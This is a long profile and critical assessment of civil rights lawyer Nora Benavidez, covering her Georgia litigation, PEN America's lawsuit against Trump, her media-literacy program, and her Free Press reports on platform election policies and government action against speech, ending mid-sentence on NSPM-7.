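# Nora Benavidez: civil rights lawyer, PEN America and Free Press

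## Her career and legal work

Nora Benavidez is an American civil rights and free speech lawyer. She is senior counsel and director of digital justice and civil rights at Free Press, a U.S. nonprofit that campaigns on media and technology policy. (The Free Press, the news outlet Bari Weiss founded, is unrelated.) She began as a litigator in Georgia, then ran the domestic free speech work of PEN America, an association of writers and journalists, and moved to Free Press in 2021.

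Benavidez leads Free Press's policy, legal and campaign work on democracy and technology. According to her staff biography (Free Press, *Nora Benavidez*), the aim is to curb "disinformation, hate and other manipulation online" while protecting privacy, civil rights and free expression. She was the lead author of reports on social media companies (*Empty Promises*, *Big Tech Backslide*) and on government action against speech (*Arresting Dissent*, *Closing Ranks*, *Chokehold*). She has also appeared before legislatures and regulators in the United States and Canada.

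Fighting false speech is legally compatible with defending free speech, because the U.S. First Amendment, which bars government from restricting speech, the press, assembly and petition, does not bind private companies. A law that made people delete lawful posts would raise a constitutional problem, but Facebook can delete the same posts under its own rules without raising one, and Benavidez can urge it to. Whether a company *should* do so is a separate question, and her last two employers have leaned toward different answers.

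### Training and work in Georgia

Benavidez earned her bachelor's degree magna cum laude from New York University's Gallatin School and her law degree from Emory University in Atlanta. At Emory she received the Dean's Public Service Award and the Pro Bono Service Medal, according to PEN America's *Nora Benavidez*. Neither PEN America nor Free Press gives the years of her degrees or her admission to the bar.

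She then worked as a staff attorney at the Georgia affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and as a civil and human rights litigator in private practice in Atlanta. PEN America's wording suggests that the ACLU job came first. Her clients had complaints about police practices, voting rights, discrimination in public schools and restrictions on speech. According to Free Press, she also handled appeals. She advised state and local lawmakers on public safety, criminal justice and open government. Election SOS's *Nora Benavidez* notes that she has also given emergency legal help at each election through the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights.

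These descriptions give only the type of work she did. Like the other biographies, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Nora Benavidez* calls the Georgia cases "significant" without naming them, so a reader can't look up what she argued or whether her clients won.

Lawyers usually bring claims like these under Section 1983, the federal statute (42 U.S.C. 1983) that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. Benavidez chairs the Georgia bar's conference on Section 1983 litigation, which is some indirect evidence of her standing in the field. Her page on the bar's training site, the State Bar of Georgia's *Ms. Nora Mae Benavidez*, offers lawyers a six-hour program on the statute from January 2025, including four hours on trial practice. A bar association would be unlikely to choose a chair who had not done this kind of work, though the role is not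 evidence of her results.

### PEN America v. Donald Trump

Her biographies name only one lawsuit, *PEN America v. Donald Trump*. PEN America filed it in federal court in Manhattan on October 16, 2018, and settled it on February 18, 2021. Section 1983 does not apply to a president. PEN America relied instead on the Declaratory Judgment Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *PEN American Center. v. Trump*. That statute allows a court to declare what the law requires of the parties. PEN America also sought an injunction ordering Trump to stop.

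Its position was that a president may criticize journalists as harshly as he likes but may not use the powers of his office to punish them. The case went to Judge Lorna G. Schofield. Schofield (2020), in *Opinion & Order*, listed five sets of alleged reprisals:

- The White House shut particular reporters out of press events. In November 2018 it also took away the credentials of CNN's Jim Acosta, a PEN America member, after he had put critical questions to Trump about the Mexican border.
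- Trump threatened the security clearances of six former national security officials after several of them had criticized him in the media, and he revoked one, that of the former CIA director John Brennan.
- He wrote on Twitter that the television networks' licenses "must be challenged and, if appropriate, revoked."
- He ordered the Postal Service to consider higher parcel prices, which would have hurt Amazon and so its main shareholder, Jeff Bezos, the owner of *The Washington Post*.
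- He directed the Justice Department to fight the merger of AT&T with Time Warner, CNN's parent company, and threatened internet companies with regulation and investigations.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so PEN America did not have to prove any of this at that stage, nor did it have to later.

PEN America relied on two First Amendment rules, which bar officials from threatening to use state power to stifle protected speech and from punishing people for speech already made. The harm it alleged was largely a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech because they fear punishment, even if none follows. In a survey of its members, 31% said they had avoided publishing on certain topics for fear of Trump's reaction, and 52% thought that criticizing his administration would put them at risk.

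The Justice Department asked Schofield to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that PEN America lacked standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show that the defendant caused it a concrete injury that a court ruling could remedy. PEN America answered that all five sets of acts belonged to a single policy of retaliation, so an injury from that policy would be enough. Schofield disagreed and considered each set of acts separately.

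The press-access claim survived most easily. Acosta was a member of PEN America and could have sued himself. He already had his credentials back, but the judge held that the injury was the continuing chill on what he and his colleagues asked and reported, and that losing a press pass was only the means of causing it. PEN America was also injured, because the First Amendment protects a right to hear willing speakers, and monitoring how the government treats the press is part of the organization's work.

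The security-clearance claim also survived because of that right to listen. The ruling does not identify any of the six officials as a PEN America member, but they were frequent commentators whose views the organization used in its work, and the threats gave them an objective reason to hold back from speaking.

The other three claims failed because the link between Trump's act and PEN America's injury was too indirect or too vague. The judge dismissed the license tweets as "Twitter vitriol." The parcel price claim depended on too many uncertain steps, since a higher price might affect Amazon, then Bezos, then the *Post*, and finally the news that PEN America's staff read. The survey did not help because PEN America had not tied the answers to these particular acts. PEN America also argued that Trump had forced it to move money from overseas work to the United States. The judge rejected this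 argument because defending journalists at home was already one of the group's core activities, and Trump had, if anything, increased the need for that work.

So on March 24, 2020, PEN America kept two of its five claims, and kept them only as requests for a declaration. Schofield refused to consider an injunction, because press passes and security clearances lie within a president's discretion and courts generally cannot order a president about in such matters. (The summary of the ruling on PEN America's own case page actually undersells it, by counting interference with press access among the dismissed claims.)

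In October 2020, the judge let the government immediately appeal the question of whether a court can issue even a declaration against a sitting president over his discretionary acts, Neumeister (2021) reported in *Literary group* for the Associated Press. Trump lost the election weeks later. The Biden administration then settled with PEN America, which dropped the suit while the government dropped its appeal. The dismissal was "without prejudice," so PEN America could sue again on the same grounds.

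Free Press's biography of Benavidez and Just Security's *Nora Benavidez* both call the lawsuit "victorious," while an earlier speaker biography, from 2021, calls it only "groundbreaking." The earlier word is easier to defend because no court ever found that Trump had violated the First Amendment, and the government admitted nothing in the settlement. The Clearinghouse mistakenly reports in its summary that the court granted declaratory relief. Schofield allowed the request to go forward but never decided it. The March 2020 ruling may persuade other judges but does not bind them, a limit that MediaPost's *PEN America Withdraws Lawsuit Against White House* contrasted with PEN America's claim of a "pathbreaking precedent."

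In Voice of America's *PEN America Lauds Settlement in Press Freedom Lawsuit*, the lead lawyer, Kristy Parker, regretted that there had been no ruling on the merits, and her colleague David Schulz conceded that the settlement alone "does not do much." Benavidez put the victory "in the long game," meaning that the next plaintiff would find it easier to sue. That seems about right. Winning standing to challenge a sitting president over threats to the press was an achievement, and an appeal might have wiped it out. But it was a partial win at an early stage, and the question that the government wanted to appeal remained open. Lisa Nicole Matthews, then president of the National Press Club, objected to the approach. She told Voice of America that presidents and reporters should settle disputes over credentials by talking, though she admitted that this had been "quite a challenge" with Trump.

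Benavidez did not appear as counsel in the suit, though several biographies credit her with having "led" it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *PEN American Center, Inc. v. Trump* (2020) does not name her among PEN America's eleven lawyers, who included Parker and others from the nonprofit Protect Democracy, two from the firm Davis Wright Tremaine and one from a Yale Law School clinic. Schofield (2020), in *Pen American Center, Inc. v. Trump*, decided the motion on the written briefs and denied a request for oral argument as moot.

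Benavidez spoke for PEN America as its director of U.S. free expression programs when it announced the settlement. She probably managed the client's side of the case, working with the outside lawyers and explaining the suit to the public, rather than litigating it herself. It is unclear whether she was at PEN America when the suit began, since neither PEN America nor Free Press gives the date she joined.

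### The disinformation-defense program

Benavidez also launched and led PEN America's program in media literacy, the skill of judging whether news is credible. PEN America had warned in a 2017 report, *Faking News*, that fear of false stories could become an excuse for "broad new government or corporate restrictions on speech." Teaching readers to check the news for themselves avoids that danger because it doesn't require anyone to remove content.

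The teaching began in 2020 under the name Knowing the News, and a campaign about election falsehoods, What to Expect When You're Electing, followed before that year's vote. Benavidez did some of the teaching herself, including a free 90-minute online session in September 2020 on how to spot manipulated content and keep it from spreading, with examples from the coming election. PEN America's *Election Disinformation* (2020) advertised the session to voters. The program worked with newsrooms and community groups.

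The best figures on reach come from 2021, when the subject had shifted to COVID-19 vaccines. PEN America joined with four organizations that serve Latino, Black, Asian American and Native American communities. Its staff held listening sessions, then trained more than 50 community leaders, on the theory that people believe someone they already know. The staff then ran four public workshops. According to PEN America's *Impact Report*, the effort directly reached 2,262 participants and viewers, and another 5,000 people watched recordings and feeds.

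Researchers at the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed workshop participants before and after the training. The lessons covered reverse image search, fact-checking sites, noticing one's emotional reaction to a headline, and "click restraint" (looking over the search results before opening the first one). Participants' chance of judging a headline correctly rose from 47% to 61%. On COVID-19 misinformation, the average rose from 53% to 82%. The share of headlines they investigated rose from 6% to 32%.

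These numbers are encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on false news probably want to get better at spotting it, and the Stanford team found a weaker effect when it showed the workshops on video to a randomly selected audience. After training, participants still got nearly four headlines in ten wrong. Because Benavidez changed jobs during 2021, the results are evidence more about the program she built than about sessions she taught.

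### Free Press and other roles

Benavidez moved to Free Press in 2021. Voice of America still quoted her as a PEN America director that March, but a speaker biography for an event later that year, *Nora Benavides* (the organizers misspelled her name), lists her in her present post. Two profile pages on PEN America's own website are less reliable. One gives her Free Press title but describes her old PEN America duties as if they were part of that job. The other, *Nora Benevidez*, lists a post at the University of Maryland that seems to come from somebody else's entry.

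At PEN America, Benavidez's main opponents were officials, and she responded to false information by training the public. Her job at Free Press added work involving technology companies. The organization works on platform accountability, the effort to hold social media companies responsible for harms their services cause, through law, public pressure or disclosure. Much of that effort concerns content moderation, which is how a platform decides, under its own rules, whether to remove, label, demote or leave up what users post. According to her State Bar of Georgia biography, Benavidez deals with Congress, the White House and federal agencies, and she both works with technology companies and pressures them.

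Free Press was already campaigning to change social media companies' practices when Benavidez arrived. In *A Message from Our Co-CEOs*, Aaron and González (2021) describe an advertising boycott of Facebook that the group helped lead, a campaign against the company's weak moderation of Spanish-language falsehoods, and a petition with 140,000 signatures to stop advertisements from Trump's political action committee. They also credit years of pressure from Free Press and its allies for Twitter's ban on Trump. But they were writing to raise funds, and the attack on the U.S. Capitol two days before the ban explains it at least as well. They write in the same letter that the group is funded only by charitable foundations and individual donors.

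PEN America's 2017 warning covered corporate as well as government restrictions on speech, while Free Press was asking companies to remove more content and to permanently remove a former president's account. The First Amendment allows companies to agree to such requests. Someone who values open debate for its own sake, regardless of who restricts it, could still object, and in her current job Benavidez is on the side that has to answer that objection.

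Benavidez founded Build the Bench, a network for Latina women entering law and public service, and sits on the Council for Responsible Social Media at Issue One, a political reform group. She is on the board of the Georgia First Amendment Foundation, and Election SOS lists her as the foundation's legislative co-chair. She has taught a course on freedom of expression in the digital age at Arizona State University's Walter Cronkite journalism school. The Los Angeles chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists gave her its Freedom of Information award in 2021.

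## Her studies of social media companies and elections

At Free Press, Benavidez led two studies of how the largest social media companies were preparing for American elections. *Empty Promises* came out in October 2022, weeks before the midterms, and *Big Tech Backslide* in December 2023, weeks before the presidential primaries. Her PEN America program had taught readers to recognize false stories, and she was now asking companies to remove such stories or at least stop recommending them.

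### Empty Promises

Free Press' *Empty Promises* (2022) graded Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube against 15 demands from Change the Terms, a coalition of more than 60 civil rights and consumer groups that Free Press co-founded. The coalition wanted companies to stop their algorithms from amplifying hate and disinformation, and to build "circuit breakers" that would temporarily slow a post as it went viral. It also wanted more human moderators across languages, an end to special treatment for politicians, and better access to data for researchers and journalists.

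Coalition members pressed these demands on the four companies in meetings over the summer of 2022. Benavidez and her colleague Rose Lang-Maso then compared the demands with each company's election announcements, terms of service and policies. They rated whether each company met a demand in a stated policy, addressed it insufficiently, or failed it. They added an asterisk where a company had disclosed too little to judge.

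Meta fully met two of the 15 demands, by banning calls to arms and by using outside fact-checkers on political ads. TikTok met one, the ban on calls to arms. Twitter and YouTube met none. Most of the other grades were "insufficient" rather than "fails," but all four companies failed on "newsworthiness" exceptions, which let prominent people keep posts up even if they would otherwise break the rules.

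A low score means that a company had not adopted the coalition's program. The scores don't measure whether companies followed their own policies, though Benavidez blurred this difference somewhat in the Free Press announcement by saying the study analyzed how companies were performing against those policies. Some of the results are also odd. TikTok and Twitter got "not applicable" on fact-checking political ads because they banned such ads, which is arguably the stronger safeguard.

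The study relied on individual cases as evidence that the companies had broken their promises. Facebook took 11 months to act on a Spanish-language post glorifying white supremacists, though it had already acted on the same post in English. TikTok removed an account that spread false claims of election fraud, but its owner kept coming back under nearly identical names. These cases prove that enforcement sometimes failed, but not how often. Free Press conceded that much of its comparison was "inconclusive" and blamed the companies' secrecy.

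Another experiment from the same season suggests that enforcement can fall far short of written policy. Researchers from Global Witness and NYU Tandon submitted 20 ads containing false election claims, in English and Spanish, aimed at battleground states. TikTok approved 90% of them, according to Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads*, and Facebook approved a significant number. YouTube rejected all of them and suspended the channel behind them, according to NYU Tandon's *Facebook and TikTok failing to prevent spreading of blatant US midterms disinformation*.

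So YouTube, which Free Press had faulted for the largest gaps in its written policies, did best. The test was small and covered only the screening of ads, not ordinary videos. Still, it is a good reason not to read the *Empty Promises* scores as a ranking of how safe each service was. (The passage of *Empty Promises* that cites the experiment mentions only the failures of Meta and TikTok.)

The companies defended their plans for the midterms. In Axios' *Report blames social media for boosting stolen-election lies* (2022), Facebook said it labeled and demoted posts that fact-checkers had found false, and Twitter cited its "pre-bunks," short notices with accurate information that users would see before they saw the rumors. Neither would have fully satisfied the coalition, but a company could reasonably prefer these measures to the ones on the list.

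### Big Tech Backslide

The second study again examined companies' published policies, checking whether they had dropped or loosened any protections during the year. It covered November 2022 to November 2023, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*. Meta, Twitter and YouTube had removed 17 policies that guarded against hate and disinformation and had laid off more than 40,000 employees and contractors, according to Free Press's announcement of the study (2023).

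Several of the changes involved political advertising. X, formerly Twitter, accepted political ads for the first time since 2019, and Meta let advertisers question the result of the last presidential election, according to MediaPost's *Report Blasts Social Platforms For Changing Course On Misinformation, Political Ads*. Meta also relaxed its transparency and labeling requirements for political ads. X disabled a feature that let Americans report election disinformation, and Meta left it to users to avoid posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false.

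Benavidez also objected to how the companies handled personal data. In *Testimony of Nora Benavidez*, written for a Canadian parliamentary hearing on the day the study came out, Benavidez (2023) said all three had weakened their privacy policies to give AI tools access to this data. This is mainly a privacy complaint, whereas the study's warnings about AI and elections concerned fabricated images and recordings that could mislead voters about candidates.

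Free Press's list of 17 policies is useful, but the count is a weak measure. Free Press called the policies "removed" and "eliminated," yet Meta had only relaxed some of its requirements for ads. The count also gives the loss of a reporting button the same weight as a decision to stop removing a whole category of falsehoods, and it leaves out the policies the companies kept. In July 2023 PolitiFact found that most of the platforms' election policies had not changed since the midterms, though enforcement was uneven.

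The retreat began before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, though Free Press called Twitter under Musk the worst offender. In early 2022, Twitter had already stopped labeling false claims about the 2020 election, according to an Associated Press story that Truth or Fiction quoted.

The layoff figure covers the companies' workforces broadly, not just content moderators. Free Press said only that "many" of the losses fell on trust and safety teams, the staff who write and enforce rules about harmful content. Benavidez's written testimony gives the figure as "nearly 41,000," while the transcript at openparliament.ca has her saying "nearly 40,000."

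YouTube's rule on the 2020 election shows the practical effect of one of these changes. On December 9, 2020, YouTube said it would remove new videos alleging that "widespread fraud or errors changed the outcome" of that year's presidential election. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found rampant violations more than a week later. But the rule had some effect. Michigan Public (2023) reported that YouTube eventually removed "tens of thousands" of videos questioning past presidential elections.

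On June 2, 2023, YouTube dropped its rule against videos claiming that fraud had cost Trump the 2020 election. It kept its ban on false information about when and where to vote. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), YouTube acknowledged that removing election denial "does curb some misinformation" but said it could also curtail political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence."

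Free Press predicted the opposite, having argued in *Empty Promises* that stolen-election claims discourage people from voting and lead to harassment of election workers and to violence like the attack on the Capitol. By that reasoning, leaving the videos up would expose more people to the claims as a new presidential campaign began. YouTube published no evidence for its judgment about violence, and counting policy changes could not show that Free Press was right. Testing either prediction would require comparing what people saw, believed and did with and without the rule.

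Meta has cited studies of the 2020 election that used its own data to claim there was "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone had meaningful effects on political beliefs or behavior. Free Press replied that Meta had let the researchers see data from only a narrow period. That is a reasonable objection to Meta's broad conclusion, but it is not evidence that the platforms changed beliefs.

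*Big Tech Backslide* is most persuasive on how unreliable voluntary promises are. In August 2022, YouTube executives assured Change the Terms that theirs was the only platform still banning claims of a stolen election, but YouTube ended the ban about nine months later.

### The policies since 2023

After these two studies, Free Press questioned 12 technology companies about their plans for the 2024 election and got some concessions. Free Press' *Democracy Deferred* (2024) reported that every platform that responded except TikTok promised to hold prominent accounts to the same standards as everyone else, a demand that all four companies had failed to meet in 2022. Experts doubted that the platforms would follow through. *Tracking Platform Integrity on the Eve of the Election* (Benavidez and Karr, 2024) rated none of the 12 companies adequate.

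The largest change came after Trump won. On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would "get rid of fact-checkers and replace them with Community Notes," which are corrections written by users. He also lifted restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. According to Brändle's *The state we're in*, the changes applied at first only to users in the United States. Meta had earned one of its two full marks in *Empty Promises* for outside fact-checking of political ads, so it would presumably lose that mark for its American service if scored again.

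Other companies made similar changes, though not on every issue. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a University of Pittsburgh timeline that runs to January 2026, includes YouTube's September 2025 decision to readmit creators it had banned under its old COVID-19 and election rules. In May 2025, Meta decided to remove expired political ads from its public Ad Library, which will make past campaigns harder to study. TikTok, however, added controls and transparency features for AI-generated content in November 2025.

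Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) used the same indicators in both years and found progress in transparency at ten of 13 companies, though *Big Tech Backslide* might lead one to expect a general decline. X was one of the three companies whose scores fell. The scores cover much more than elections, so they don't refute Benavidez, but they suggest that a company can disclose more about itself while prohibiting less.

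The closest thing to a test of whether the loosening caused harm is a June 2026 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. The center analyzed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, from the six months before and after Meta relaxed its rules. Violent threats rose steeply, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), which fits Benavidez's prediction. But a new president and a new Congress took office at about the same time, and the study cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the new rules.

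### The censorship objection

Republicans in Congress object that campaigns against disinformation are censorship by proxy. They argue that officials who could not order the removal of a lawful post can still pressure companies that fear regulation, while academics and advocacy groups tell the companies what to take down. They say the user loses as much as if the government had deleted the post. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, acted on this theory in 2023 when he demanded documents from leading disinformation researchers, whom he accused of suppressing conservative speech.

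The legal premise is sound, and PEN America relied on the same rule about official threats in its suit against Trump. But it is hard to prove that a threat, rather than the company's own judgment, led to a removal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about the Biden administration's contacts with platforms, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing and did not decide whether the contacts were unlawful. Google later sent Jordan a letter blaming YouTube's bans on pressure from that administration, which TBPN Digest's *YouTube restores accounts banned over COVID and election policy violations* (2025) summarized. Google's account calls for some caution because the company was by then explaining itself to the party in power.

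Benavidez's side replies that the First Amendment restrains government, not companies. A platform that removes a false video is exercising its own right to decide what to publish, and an advocacy group that urges it to do so is exercising the right to petition and criticize. Free Press made the first point in comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), adding that government interference with moderation risks coercion. Groups with little sympathy for Free Press's demands agree about the law. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, says the First Amendment protects content policies, and the free speech group FIRE accepts that private platforms may set whatever rules they like.

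This is a good answer to the charge of unconstitutional censorship for the scorecards themselves, because they are a private group's public criticism of private companies. Meta and YouTube were also free to ignore the criticism, and largely did.

The Justice Department has since turned to antitrust law, which, unlike the First Amendment, binds private companies. In July 2025 it filed a statement in an antitrust case about the "deplatforming of rival viewpoints." *AI, Antitrust & the Marketplace of Ideas* (Stucke, 2026) cites the statement as a sign of antitrust's role in protecting competition among ideas.

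There is also a factual dispute about whether moderation disfavors conservatives. In a 2025 review of the research for Tech Policy Press, Paul Barrett concludes that designs built to maximize engagement, if anything, favor right-wing content. *Empty Promises* relied on his earlier work for its claim that YouTube amplifies hate and lies. Even if Barrett is right about how platforms rank content, a particular removal could still be unfair.

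The libertarian magazine Reason welcomed Meta's 2025 changes as an end to years of placating activists and government. When a few companies carry so much of a country's political debate, misjudging what is false silences many people, and the First Amendment gives them no remedy. Benavidez can answer that harassment and threats also drive people offline, but that is a claim about consequences, and neither of her studies collected the kind of evidence needed to support it.

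The constitutional reply is weaker when advocates appeal to lawmakers instead of companies. *Big Tech Backslide* called for legislation to limit data collection, ban algorithmic discrimination, require regular disclosures and support a private right to sue. Limits on data collection raise few speech problems, because they don't depend on what anyone posts. A ban on algorithmic discrimination is harder to judge. It would resemble existing civil rights law if it applied to ads for housing or jobs, but it could put a court in charge of editorial choices if it applied to how a platform ranks political posts. Free Press' *Major Tech Platforms Fall Short* also measured companies against the European Union's Digital Services Act, which carries fines of up to 6% of global revenue. The First Amendment does not govern European law, but Cato groups the act with New York's hate speech law and the Texas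 and Florida laws that would force platforms to carry certain political speech. Cato says the people trying to regulate moderation through such laws often misunderstand it.

The study's request that lawmakers "leverage agency and White House authority to pursue accountability" is the most open to criticism. If the president's agencies pursue companies partly for moderating too little, a company may remove lawful posts to keep the agencies away, which is what the Republicans allege. The next president also inherits that authority. In 2025 the FTC under Trump opened an inquiry into whether platforms were moderating too much, and ARTICLE 19 (2025), an international free expression group, warned that the inquiry could push platforms to suppress views opposed to the government's.

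## Her studies of government action against speech and protest

Benavidez studied state legislatures before she graded technology companies. At PEN America she led two studies of bills on protest, and at Free Press she returned to government action with two studies of the second Trump administration. Her legal basis is stronger here than in her work on platforms because the First Amendment binds government officials, though it is often harder to decide what counts as a restriction.

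### State bills on protest

In PEN America's *Arresting Dissent* (2020), Benavidez and her colleague James Tager counted 116 bills restricting protest that state legislators proposed from 2015 through 2019. Fifteen states enacted 23 of them. PEN America built its database of the bills with Fordham Law School's Leitner Center. The count covered bills aimed primarily at constraining the right to assemble, including those about things that naturally or foreseeably happen at a protest, such as marchers stepping into the street.

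Some bills widened the definitions of crimes like rioting and trespass, or raised their penalties. Others made protesters pay for policing or cleanup, or banned masks. A few protected people who harm protesters. A 2017 Florida bill, which failed, would have shielded drivers who unintentionally killed someone blocking a road.

The bills often came soon after particular protests. Demonstrations against the Dakota Access Pipeline began in North Dakota in April 2016, and the next January legislators there proposed six bills, four of which became law. Protesters marched on Minnesota highways in 2016, and within months legislators proposed five bills on blocking highways or traffic. The timing is good evidence that the protests provoked the bills, but weaker evidence that legislators disliked the protesters' message, since someone can object to a blocked highway regardless of who is blocking it.

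PEN America found six bills in 2015 and 2016 combined, then 56 in 2017, 17 in 2018 and 37 in 2019. Part of the jump in 2017 may come from better record-keeping, because PEN America consulted a tracker run by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law that dates only from early that year. The counts may also vary because some legislatures, including North Dakota's, meet in regular session only in odd-numbered years.

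The totals give equal weight to very different measures. Arizona legislators first proposed making it a felony to wear a disguise at a public event to avoid recognition. The version they passed only lets a judge consider mask-wearing when sentencing someone for another crime. PEN America still objected to this much milder law.

PEN America's *Closing Ranks* (2021) used the same method for June 2020 to mid-March 2021, the months after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. Legislators in 33 states introduced 100 proposals, and six became law. PEN America classed 29 of the 100 as "kitchen sink" bills, which combined at least three restrictions. Florida's new law made blocking traffic punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Tennessee made camping on state grounds a felony, and people convicted of felonies there also lose the right to vote.

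PEN America called this a "staggering escalation," comparing 100 bills in about ten months with 110 in the three years from 2017 to 2019. The comparison is a little unfair because the ten months included the start of the 2021 sessions, when many legislatures take up new bills. PEN America acknowledges this in a footnote. But a fairer comparison also shows an increase. Legislators introduced 73 of the 100 bills in the roughly ten weeks after the January 6 riot at the Capitol, compared with 56 in all of 2017. PEN America could identify only one of the 73 that clearly responded to the riot.

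Both studies argue that even failed bills discourage people from protesting, but neither measured whether anyone stayed home. *Arresting Dissent* came out two days after George Floyd's murder, as mass protests were beginning. The 23 laws hadn't prevented those protests, though they may have deterred some people. PEN America had a more practical concern, that few of the laws would reach a judge. Opponents had challenged only two of the 23 in court, partly because a protester may have to risk arrest to bring a challenge.

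### Chokehold

In *Chokehold*, Benavidez (2025) moved from state bills to the federal government's conduct in the first year of Trump's second term. Free Press reviewed reporting on more than 500 actions, from verbal threats to lawsuits and troop deployments, and put nearly 200 of the "most potent" in a timeline. It drew on existing lists, especially the Trump Action Tracker of Christina Pagel, a professor at University College London.

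Each entry has a label for its target and another for its method. The six targeted sectors are the media, universities, corporations, lawyers and judges, government agencies and their staff, and civil society, which includes protesters and nonprofits. The five methods are:

- threatening would-be opponents
- using regulators to punish them
- militarized policing
- exploiting large companies' willingness to give in
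- ignoring, removing or falsifying information

The suspension of Jimmy Kimmel's ABC late-night show in September 2025 involved several of these methods. Kimmel had commented on Republicans' response to the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcast stations, warned that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC's parent company, Disney, took the show off the air, as did the station owners Nexstar and Sinclair. Viewers canceled their Disney subscriptions, and Disney reversed its decision. Benavidez credits the cancellations for the reversal, but she offers no evidence of how Disney reached it.

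The government kept its leverage over ABC. Carr later indicated that the network's decision not to air a Trump speech about the 2020 election would count in a review of its licenses, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The claim over Trump's license tweets failed in *PEN America v. Donald Trump*. A plaintiff would have a much better argument in the Kimmel case, because the head of the licensing agency made the threat himself and the broadcasters did what he wanted.

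Trump's stated policy is against such pressure. On the first day of his second term, he signed an executive order, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship." In it he accused the Biden administration of coercing social media companies into suppressing speech, barred federal officials from unconstitutionally restricting citizens' speech, and told the attorney general to investigate the previous administration. Benavidez makes this order the first entry in her timeline because, she argues, it recast work on public health and election falsehoods as censorship. That is a strange choice, since the order's ban on unconstitutional restrictions is sound, and the better complaint is that Carr ignored it.

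She also writes that Trump's January orders "carry little more weight than press releases." But executive orders bind federal agencies, and she traces the later detention of foreign students to one of those orders.

Some entries, such as Elon Musk's access to the Treasury's payment system, have only a loose connection to speech. Benavidez concedes that the order stripping job protections from many career officials is "not a speech policy per se." She also counts the platforms' weaker moderation as capitulation to Trump. She may be right about their motive, but leaving more posts up is not censorship.

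Benavidez also makes careless mistakes. She attributes an investigation of Verizon to the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, but the Reuters article she links to is about the chairman of the FCC. Her source for a 2025 freeze on grants is an article from September 2023. These errors are small, but they suggest that readers should check an entry before relying on it.

Her ranking of the targets also needs more support. She concludes that the administration targeted the press most, yet her entries for January and February include ten about government workers and institutions and seven about the media. The press may still have been treated worst, but a count of incidents can't show whether it was.

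The strongest entries are those that judges have examined. In March 2025, masked federal agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts who had co-written an op-ed criticizing the university's response to protests over Gaza. Later that year, in a case brought by the American Association of University Professors, Judge William G. Young ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment through a policy of arresting and deporting noncitizen students and faculty for their views. He held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens. In November, another judge ruled for Education Department employees after the administration rewrote their out-of-office emails to blame Democrats for the government shutdown.

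Benavidez also cites the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, which counted at least 39 judges who had ruled against the administration by mid-2025. That figure covers presidential overreach in general, so it doesn't show how often the administration lost speech cases. Many of the speech rulings she describes were temporary orders. She adds that the Supreme Court had mostly avoided the constitutional questions by deciding cases on narrow procedural grounds.

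### Is the campaign unprecedented?

Benavidez's boldest claim is that the speed and scale of these actions are "unprecedented in U.S. history." Her catalogue of selected incidents shows their range and repeated patterns, but Free Press made no such catalogue for any earlier president, so it has nothing to compare the 200 incidents with. Pagel's tracker, which supplied some of them, is also about Trump. More active tracking will produce a longer list even if officials behave no worse.

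Benavidez bases the comparison largely on the opinions of scholars and civil liberties lawyers, along with a few numbers. The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance issued 20 alerts about American democracy from January to April 2025, twice as many as in either of the previous two full years. That is useful, but those years cover only the end of the Biden administration. She also notes that Trump signed a record 143 executive orders in his first 100 days, but that count includes orders on every subject. The Economist Intelligence Unit's rating of the United States as a "flawed democracy" doesn't support the comparison, because Benavidez dates it to 2024, before Trump returned to office, and it actually goes back to the index for 2016.

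Some earlier crackdowns on speech may also have been as severe. During World War I, the Wilson administration prosecuted about 2,000 people under the Espionage and Sedition Acts, and the socialist leader Eugene Debs received a ten-year sentence for a speech. In an August 2026 court brief, FIRE, the Cato Institute and other groups argued more carefully that the scale of the assault on free expression had "not been seen since the Second Red Scare," the anticommunist campaign of the 1940s and 1950s, according to Protect Democracy's *New amicus brief criticizes NSPM-7-authorized surveillance* (2026).

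This is still a grave charge, and two of the groups making it have little sympathy for Free Press's views on regulating technology companies. The breadth may be new, with one administration pressing broadcasters, universities, law firms and foreign students all within a year. *Chokehold* supports that narrower claim fairly well.

Benavidez's recommendations start with collective resistance. She wants newsrooms to retain lawyers, law firms to take free speech cases without charge, foundations to fund groups that the government targets, and the public to keep protesting. Her evidence gives some support for resisting. Columbia University agreed to change its protest and disciplinary rules after the federal government withheld $400 million, and the government then made demands of other universities.

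The longer-term proposals mostly come from Free Press's existing program of data privacy, public funding for journalism and less media consolidation. One is to "ban billionaire control" of media and technology companies where there are no accountability checks. That would give the government more say over who may own a newspaper or a network, an uncomfortable power to request in a report about officials punishing news outlets.

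### NSPM-7 and Enemies of the State

NSPM-7 is Trump's presidential memorandum of September 25, 2025 on "domestic terrorism and organized political violence." He explained his reasons in the text, published as the White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). He cited Kirk's assassination, the 2024 killing of a health care executive, two attempts on his own life, and a rise of more than 1,000% in attacks on immigration officers, for which he gave no underlying numbers. He argued that organized campaigns were behind the violence, so investigators should pursue the organizers and funders as well as the attackers. His main orders were:

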